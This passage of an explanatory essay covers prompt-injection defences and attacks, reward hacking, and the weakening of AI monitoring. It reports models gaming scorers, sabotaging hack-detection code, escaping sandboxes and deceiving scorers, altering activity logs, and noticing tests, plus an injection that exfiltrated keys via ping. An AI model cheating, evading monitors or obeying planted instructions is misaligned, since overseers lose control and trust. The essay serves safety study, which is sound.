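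The gates only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 68.3 percent without them and 67.2 percent with them when the prompt included five worked examples. With ASIDE it scored 52.1 percent. For agents, the effect varied by benchmark. A Llama model with gates completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks than the original, but its success rate on another benchmark, AgentDyn, fell from 33.7 to 18.3 percent. GPT-OSS-20B also became worse at reporting injections, which a user might well want to know about even if the attack failed. In one test, it flagged 3 percent of the injected emails with the gates, compared with 11 percent without them.

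### Fixing the plan outside the model

CaMeL takes the control decisions away from the model that reads untrusted text. David C describes the paper that introduced it, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), as one of the first major publications on preventing injection by design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name:

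1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program opens the notes, finds the address and the document's name, and sends the document.
2. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, a "quarantined" model extracts it. This model has no tools, so if a command in the notes fools it, all it can do is return a wrong value.
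4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each use of a tool, it checks the values against rules that people have written.

An attacker who edits the notes can't add a step to the program. They could still replace Bob's address with their own, so CaMeL needs step 4. The interpreter can detect that the address came from a file other people can edit, and stop or ask the user before sending a private document there.

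CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee doesn't depend on either model resisting an attack, but it applies only to what the rules cover. For example, it doesn't prevent a quarantined model from writing a misleading summary if the user only wanted something to read.

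Writing the rules is hard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Whoever put ping on the approved list probably thought it was harmless. A malicious instruction in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the address that ping looked up.

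Fixing the plan early also rules out some useful work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often need instructions they find along the way, such as a tool's documentation. Web browsers have a similar problem with code that pages load as they run, and they handle it by restricting what that code can do. But a browser can usually identify which site the code came from, while an agent often can't determine who wrote a sentence.

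### How current models score

Developers have so far relied mainly on training. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses it both to train its models and to test them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the September results for its strongest model at the time. The October figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by 鲍 in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, although OpenAI mostly publishes the share resisted.

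| Model | Direct attacks, percent | Indirect attacks, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05 | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01 | 2.87 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21 | 4.20 |

Indirect attacks are harder to stop. Newer models don't always do better. The August figure for GPT-5.6 Luna was 2.94 percent, lower than its successor's, but OpenAI may have changed the attacks between the two tests, which could explain the difference. TechRepublic adds that these figures are not the probability of a real break-in.

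A low success rate per attempt can still be too high when an attacker can keep trying. The chances compound, as they did for soldered joints and long answers. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a success rate of 0.21 percent would have an even chance of getting through at least once in about 330 attempts. At 2.87 percent, it would take 24. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others and a wording that failed once will probably fail again, but an attacker can still make many attempts because sending an email costs almost nothing.

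Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tested repeated attempts with 1,810 attacks collected in its public competitions. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this result in Astra's system card, and Astra's safeguards were on during the test. The result supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, but Astra's 8.5 percent is much higher than the 0.21 percent figure.

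### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

GPT-5.6 Luna's measured resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the test method. On InjecAgent's tasks, it resisted all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 36 percent of attacks succeeded when they came from a model that Shilov and colleagues had trained against it. Only the attack changed between those two tests. Luna also failed 2.94 percent of OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests, but those used different tasks, so comparing that rate with the 36 percent doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker.

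A fixed test measures how a model handles existing attacks, and developers can train against those. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, meaning their scores were too high to distinguish one model from another. An adaptive attacker starts with the finished model, sees which attempts come closest to succeeding and improves them.

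Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help a model resist new ones, according to research covered in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then trained a separate copy of it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. Against new attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other copy failed on up to 11. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four comparisons. The researchers think that each tool kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mostly contained more versions of the same attacks.

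They then rewarded the attacking tool for finding new techniques, and trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Fixed attacks on these agents succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. Adaptive tests are also incomplete, because a better attacker might find what the first one missed, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a successful attack is that it is vulnerable.

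### Applying the replacement test

The recruitment tool's task is to score a CV on the candidate's qualifications, and it fails when a command in the CV changes the score. The feature to replace is the single stream, in which the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV in the same form. A design that reliably treated everything in the CV as information would prevent this failure and still let the tool do its whole task, because scoring a CV never requires obeying it. This part of prompt injection is therefore an artifact. It hasn't dissolved, since current models still use a single stream and developers have only made the attack less likely to work. ASIDE and the gates are attempts to replace the single stream, but neither completely separates instructions from data.

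Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop the candidate from claiming a degree they don't have. The CV has to affect the model's score, so whoever writes the CV has some control over the result.

The same is true of actions. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book whatever meeting time a client proposes by email. The assistant must book Tuesday if the client writes "Tuesday" and Thursday if the client writes "Thursday", so the client can choose among all the actions the user has left open. An assistant that ignored the email would be immune to this influence, but it couldn't do the job. This part of the problem is inherent in acting on information from people one can't fully trust, and a human secretary faces it too.

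How much harm untrusted data can do depends on what the user has delegated. A client who can choose only a meeting time can't do much damage. If a user asks an assistant to pay the invoices in an inbox, CaMeL can prevent an invoice from adding an unrelated step, such as forwarding the user's files, and can require approval before money goes to a new bank account. But if the rules allow payment to any account printed on an invoice, the assistant will pay a convincing fake even if it contains no instructions.

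## Reward hacking: what stronger systems do with a flawed measure

Reward hacking comes from a gap between the score developers train a system on and what they want it to do, so it can happen without an attacker. A more capable system is better at finding high scores, including undeserved ones, so progress could make the problem worse. In some tests in 2025, leading models cheated more than their predecessors, but by late 2026 several developers' newest models cheated much less.

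### Passing the tests without fixing the program

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a function that gives the number of days in February. The function always returns 28. Three tests check it, for the years 2023, 2024 and 2100, and the one for 2024 fails. (2100 will not be a leap year, because a century year is one only if it divides by 400.) A real fix adds the leap-year rule. The agent could instead add one line:

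`if year == 2024: return 29`

All three tests now pass. There are 97 leap years from 2001 to 2400, so the old function was right for 303 of those 400 years and the new one is right for 304. The test score rose from 67 to 100 percent while accuracy rose from 75.75 to 76 percent. The agent could also have deleted the failing test or changed the testing software to always report success.

The three tests are a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal because it is easier to check. Exams that give no credit for "I don't know" are another flawed proxy, because they reward guessing. A proxy can work well for a long time. Among honest attempts to write the leap-year rule, the one that passes more tests is probably better. The proxy fails when the agent's options include programs that pass the tests without implementing the rule correctly.

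### When a proxy is safe to improve

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher proxy score can never go with a worse result. They describe a system by its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let *J*(*π*) be the true reward that policy *π* earns on average and *P*(*π*) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two available policies with

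*P*(*π*′) > *P*(*π*) and *J*(*π*′) < *J*(*π*).

Switching from *π* to *π*′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable. Any rise in the score is worth at least 1 to the owner, and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most 1, so a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

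Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with some probability. Suppose *π* cleans the attic half the time, the bedroom half the time and the kitchen always, earning a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If *π*′ cleans the attic 60 percent of the time, the bedroom half the time and the kitchen never, it earns 1.1 on both. Switching from *π* to *π*′ therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.9.

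The theorem generalises this to any set of available policies that contains an open set, which means that for at least one policy, every small enough change to its action probabilities gives another available policy. If each reward gives different values to at least two of these policies, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best. Ruling out bad policies therefore doesn't make it easier to find an unhackable proxy.

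A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An open set of policies always includes policies that differ by such a change, but a finite list may not. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list whose policies don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, though they don't guarantee that anyone can find it.

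The proof never refers to how a system chooses its actions. A transformer, a state-space model and a lookup table all have policies, so replacing one with another does not repair a proxy. (A real computer can represent only finitely many policies, but they lie so close together that an unhackable proxy would have to be almost equivalent to the true reward.)

However, a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that cause the trouble. The theorem also covers only simplified worlds with finitely many situations. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They point out that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, yet the mere possibility would make its score hackable, because that policy has a low score and a high true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a proxy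 is hackable only if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than some baseline, such as ordinary human driving.

### Two experiments from 2022

The harm a flawed proxy does in practice depends on how strongly a system optimizes for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models from the GPT-3 generation. A "gold" model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Smaller proxy models were trained to imitate its preferences on up to 90,000 comparisons between answers. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, software kept the one the proxy scored highest, and Gao and colleagues scored that answer with the gold model.

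They found that the true reward followed

*d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model usually writes. It is the square root of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the best of *n* answers is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant *a* gives the initial benefit of selecting, and *b* gives the rate at which the proxy's flaws eat into it. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the round numbers *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, that means a peak at 5 and zero at 10:

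| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The last two rows are far beyond the range they tested. With weaker proxies, the true reward already peaked and then declined within that range.

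They also compared two language models selecting against the same proxy. The larger, stronger model did not exploit it more under equal pressure, and both peaked at nearly the same *d*.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that strength made more difference. They trained small reinforcement-learning agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell while the flawed reward held steady or rose, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

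One agent controlled a car joining a highway. People wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Say nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten slow to 80 kilometres an hour. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine can do 100, which makes the average 90. The smaller networks learned to merge, but the larger ones learned to stop, which left the car's passengers stuck. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. In the other four cases, including both versions of the video game, the flawed reward did no such damage.

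The two experiments are dated, and neither shows how a current model behaves. They still help with the replacement test, because reward hacking occurred in both tiny networks and language models, and with two ways of raising the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) removed another part, the separate reward model, by training language models directly on recorded preferences. Too much training still made the answers worse, along the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. The problem seems inherent in any design that searches for high scores on an imperfect measure. A system that only imitates people avoids it, but developers use reinforcement learning because they want systems that do better than the human examples.

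### Models that knew they were cheating

The traffic agent could not have known that people in cars want to arrive. Pretraining taught newer models a great deal about what people want, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) showed that this knowledge wasn't enough to stop them from exploiting flawed measures. METR had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

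METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in at least 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks were also harder. The true rates on both sets may be higher, since METR's two detection methods each missed some cheating that the other caught.

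After one of these hacks, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as research with real-world consequences, though METR thinks the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived. METR also pays people to do its tasks and gives them a bonus for high scores. It knew of only one person who had cheated in a comparable way.

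Cheating on a programming test does little harm by itself. In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The team first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, such as making a program stop early with a signal that means "success" so that the testing software records a pass. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

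At the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour. When the team asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software in 12 percent of runs. Safety training based on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues later found the same gap in an ordinary Claude model.

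One of the best remedies was to change the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as ever, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The team suggests that models learn from human text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the association. The team had picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour but gives little evidence of how often it does.

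### Where the rates rose and fell

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of its runs, and that the later and more capable o3 hacked it in 88 percent.

The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tested 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks that left room for cheating. The table gives some of its results, most of them as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

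| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did better than Opus 5. Small differences between models mean little, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one of its cases, an agent told to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using, which is closer to a side effect.

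Developers reveal little about what they changed. OpenAI says its improvements to GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one in the table, ranged from the mix of pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and it warns that models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

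Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model exploited flaws in some of its eight settings. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment from which the researchers had removed the known leaks. Nearly every model still tried to get hold of the answer. Some looked for the official fix in the project's history, while others tried to recover deleted data or searched the disk for a newer copy of the program. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models, which have the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table.

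The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which helps to explain why greater capability seems both to reduce reward hacking and to increase it. A model that can work out the leap-year rule can pass a test without writing a special case for 2024. *SpecBench* (2026) compared the scores of agents' programs on tests the agents could see with their scores on hidden tests. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests. Every model scored lower on the hidden tests, but the drop was smaller for stronger models. However, a stronger model can also cheat in more ways, and people give it harder work, on which an honest attempt may fail. A low rate of reward hacking on today's ordinary tasks may therefore not last when the tasks change.

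A low rate of reward hacking in one setting is also weak evidence of a low rate in another. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that researchers discovered most known cases only after the fact, in leading models that they couldn't easily study under controlled conditions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by planting exploits in 21 games and recording which models use them. How often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it would in another, even with exploits of the same type.

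The stakes have also grown. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Better checks and exact ones

One reply is that the tests are faulty and people should write better ones. This works completely for the February function. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so 400 tests cover every case, and only a correct program can pass them all.

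Most programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so developers look for cheating as well as errors. METR warns against simply punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it. Suppose that on some hard task an honest attempt earns the reward 5 percent of the time. An obvious cheat always passes the tests, but the monitor catches it 99 percent of the time, so it earns the reward only 1 percent of the time. If the monitor misses half of the subtle cheats, they earn the reward 50 percent of the time, and training will favour them over honest attempts. METR would prefer that developers use the monitor to find each loophole and then close it.

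When the check consists of people's preferences, collecting more of them helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the average improvement over the starting model is at most

*σ*√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the square of the distance *d* that developers allow, *σ* is the spread in the quality of answers, and *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With *p* = 1 and no limit on distance, 300,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 5.2*σ*, and a hundred times as many allow at most 6.0*σ*, which is 16 percent more. The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. This is too pessimistic for real models, but a curve of the same shape closely fitted the results of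 experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

Mathematics has a much better check. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer verifies every step, so an argument that only sounds convincing gets no reward. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, but nobody had to read them all to know that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, and published the result as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

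People do have to read the statement of the theorem. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is one-half. Suppose someone had mistakenly added the assumption that the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the theorem would have been easy to prove, and Lean would have accepted a proof that had nothing to do with the hypothesis. Readers also need to check which assumptions a proof makes, because Lean lets users declare an axiom without proving it.

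This is a small job for the Riemann hypothesis, since the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. Other problems can take more judgement. OpenAI also put its September results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, into Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The official description of that prize problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Lean can confirm such a proof, but people had to decide that those four statements were the right ones.

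Programmers can prove things about software in the same way, and they meet the same difficulty. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even the 400 tests for February depend on the choice of the Gregorian calendar, in which 1700 was not a leap year. Britain had not yet adopted that calendar, so February 1700 had 29 days there, and a program that passed every test would give a historian of Britain the wrong answer.

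Exact checking, like the defences against buffer overflows, needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. Where people can write one, exact checking removes a large part of reward hacking, and AI systems have used it to do advanced mathematics. Nobody has such a statement for a fair news summary, a good hospital policy or an assistant that respects its user's wishes. There, better checks narrow the gap between the measure and the goal, but a stronger system searches more thoroughly for ways to exploit what remains.

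### Noise or a wrong aim

A flaw in a measure attracts a system in the same direction every time. Many AI failures look more like accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which of these will dominate as models become more capable, using a standard way to split errors:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose the owner of a thermostat wants it set to 20 degrees, and three assistants each set it four times.

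| Settings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 20, 26, 20, 26 | 23 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. A low value fits a system that consistently pursues the wrong aim, and a high value fits a "hot mess". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question.

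Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that didn't fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues split answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent and about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent, while on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. A higher share doesn't mean the larger models were more erratic, because the share can rise while variance itself falls. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the share due to variance rises from 20 to 50 percent.

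Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are only modest evidence for this, because the models they tested are well behind those of late 2026 and the tasks had clear right answers. In the software tasks, they measured error by the tests that a program failed, so a hack that passed every test would have counted as no error. An agent might also cheat by a different method in each run, so that its programs seem to vary at random even though its aim stays the same.

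They acknowledge the main limitation, which makes reward hacking more important. Bias can arise because a model fails to learn its training objective or because the objective itself is wrong. They believe their tasks had no meaningful mistakes in the objective. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that the resulting bias will come to dominate, because greater capability reduces variance and failures of learning but does not correct the objective.

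Noise is also easier to reduce than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of a model's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging would bring the assistant that alternates between 17 and 23 to the right temperature, but the one that always chooses 23 would stay at 23.

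## Safeguards that depend on today's designs

A new design can remove a protection as well as a problem. If the protection was a side effect of the old design, developers may not have listed it, and so won't check whether the new design has it. This happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. AI developers could repeat the mistake. People can now read much of a model's reasoning, learn about its conduct from tests, and count on its weights staying the same after testing, but none of these is guaranteed to last.

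### A fault that only blew fuses

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the machine back to the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR made by adding a computer to radiotherapy machines that already worked without one. The computer only added convenience, and the hardware kept its interlocks, devices that stop the beam from coming on when the machine is set up wrongly. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. It reused software from both older machines but left out some of their interlocks, relying on the computer to do the monitoring.

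The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made in that time. One part of the program then positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and apparently nothing compared the two.

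The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one requested, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in under a second. He died five months later. The same thing happened to another patient at the centre in April, and he died within three weeks.

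The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the centre's Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were triggering the bug. As Leveson and Turner explain, the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and kept it from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

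Losing those independent circuits was the change that mattered in the Tyler deaths. Both the bug and computer control predated the Therac-25. By the replacement test, a machine with the bug blows a fuse if it has the circuits and can kill someone if it doesn't. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single cause, and they criticise AECL's software practices and slow response. But the repairs support the view that the circuits were important. Inspectors could not establish that the software was reliable, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, so AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

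The interlocks had also hidden the fault. Suppose a bug sets up the beam wrongly in one treatment in 1,000, and the interlock misses one in 10,000 of these errors. Patients then receive an overdose once in 10 million treatments, and the software looks reliable. Without the interlock, the rate is one in 1,000. The old machine's safety record reflected the software and the interlock together, but AECL carried over only the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

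### Reasoning in words

Writing out a chain of thought improves a model's answers and gives people and monitoring models a set of steps to read. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do before it writes a token. On harder problems, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the calculation. The text is still an incomplete record, because a model can do easier work without writing and may write reasons that differ from the real ones.

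*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without writing out its steps. At each step, Coconut feeds the last layer's vector back into the model instead of turning it into a token, and it returns to tokens only for the answer. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. The small GPT-2 model used in the paper has vectors of 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, though the model probably uses only a fraction of that capacity.

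| Test | Written steps: percent correct (tokens) | Coconut: percent correct (steps and tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 42.9 (25) | 34.1 (8) |
| Logic puzzles that need planning (ProsQA) | 77.5 (49) | 97.0 (14) |

Coconut did much better on the puzzles, where its vectors seemed to keep several possible next steps open at once, but worse at mathematics. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these figures are better evidence that the method can work than of how much it would help a current model.

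Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a larger model with another method, recurrent depth. Before it writes each token, the model passes its vectors repeatedly through the same block of four layers. With 32 repetitions and two more layers at each end, the calculation is 132 layers deep. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, but extra repetitions improved its results on reasoning tests up to the point where it used about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters.

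In July 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They warned that it could disappear if reinforcement learning made the text drift away from plain language, if developers trained models on how their reasoning looked, or if new architectures no longer needed words. They asked developers to measure how well monitors could use the reasoning and to consider the results when choosing a design.

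### Whether a released model reasons in vectors

One leading model probably used recurrent depth by late 2026. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites a September report in The Information that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. A TechCrunch story, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), identifies the technique as recurrent depth. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

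Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are consistent with the reports. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about six. The tests show that Astra can do much more without writing than those models could, but they can't show which design feature is responsible.

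Astra still writes out its reasoning, unlike a pure Coconut model. OpenAI reported that this reasoning had become much harder to monitor, and that Astra agents had sometimes tried to alter records of their own activity or weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases the written reasoning still revealed what the agents were doing, and METR found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

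OpenAI has said it aims to avoid strong training pressure on written reasoning, so that the text stays informative, and will publish monitorability results with its reasoning models. This policy addresses one of the dangers Korbak and colleagues listed, but a change of architecture could still make written reasoning less necessary.

Like Astra, Gemini 4 Argon has become harder to monitor, according to Google DeepMind. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one simulation, a monitor that saw only a model's actions missed 45 percent of the sandbox escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, though Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64 percent of runs. Greater capability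 can therefore weaken monitoring even if the architecture stays the same.

### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers how models respond to being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

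The 96 percent figure tells us that the idea occurred to the model. It doesn't tell us how often the model decided that the idea was true, or whether it then acted differently. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *t* when it believes it is in a test and at a rate *u* when it believes the situation is real. If it takes a fraction *q* of tests and a fraction *r* of real tasks to be tests, its rate of misbehaviour in real use exceeds the measured rate by

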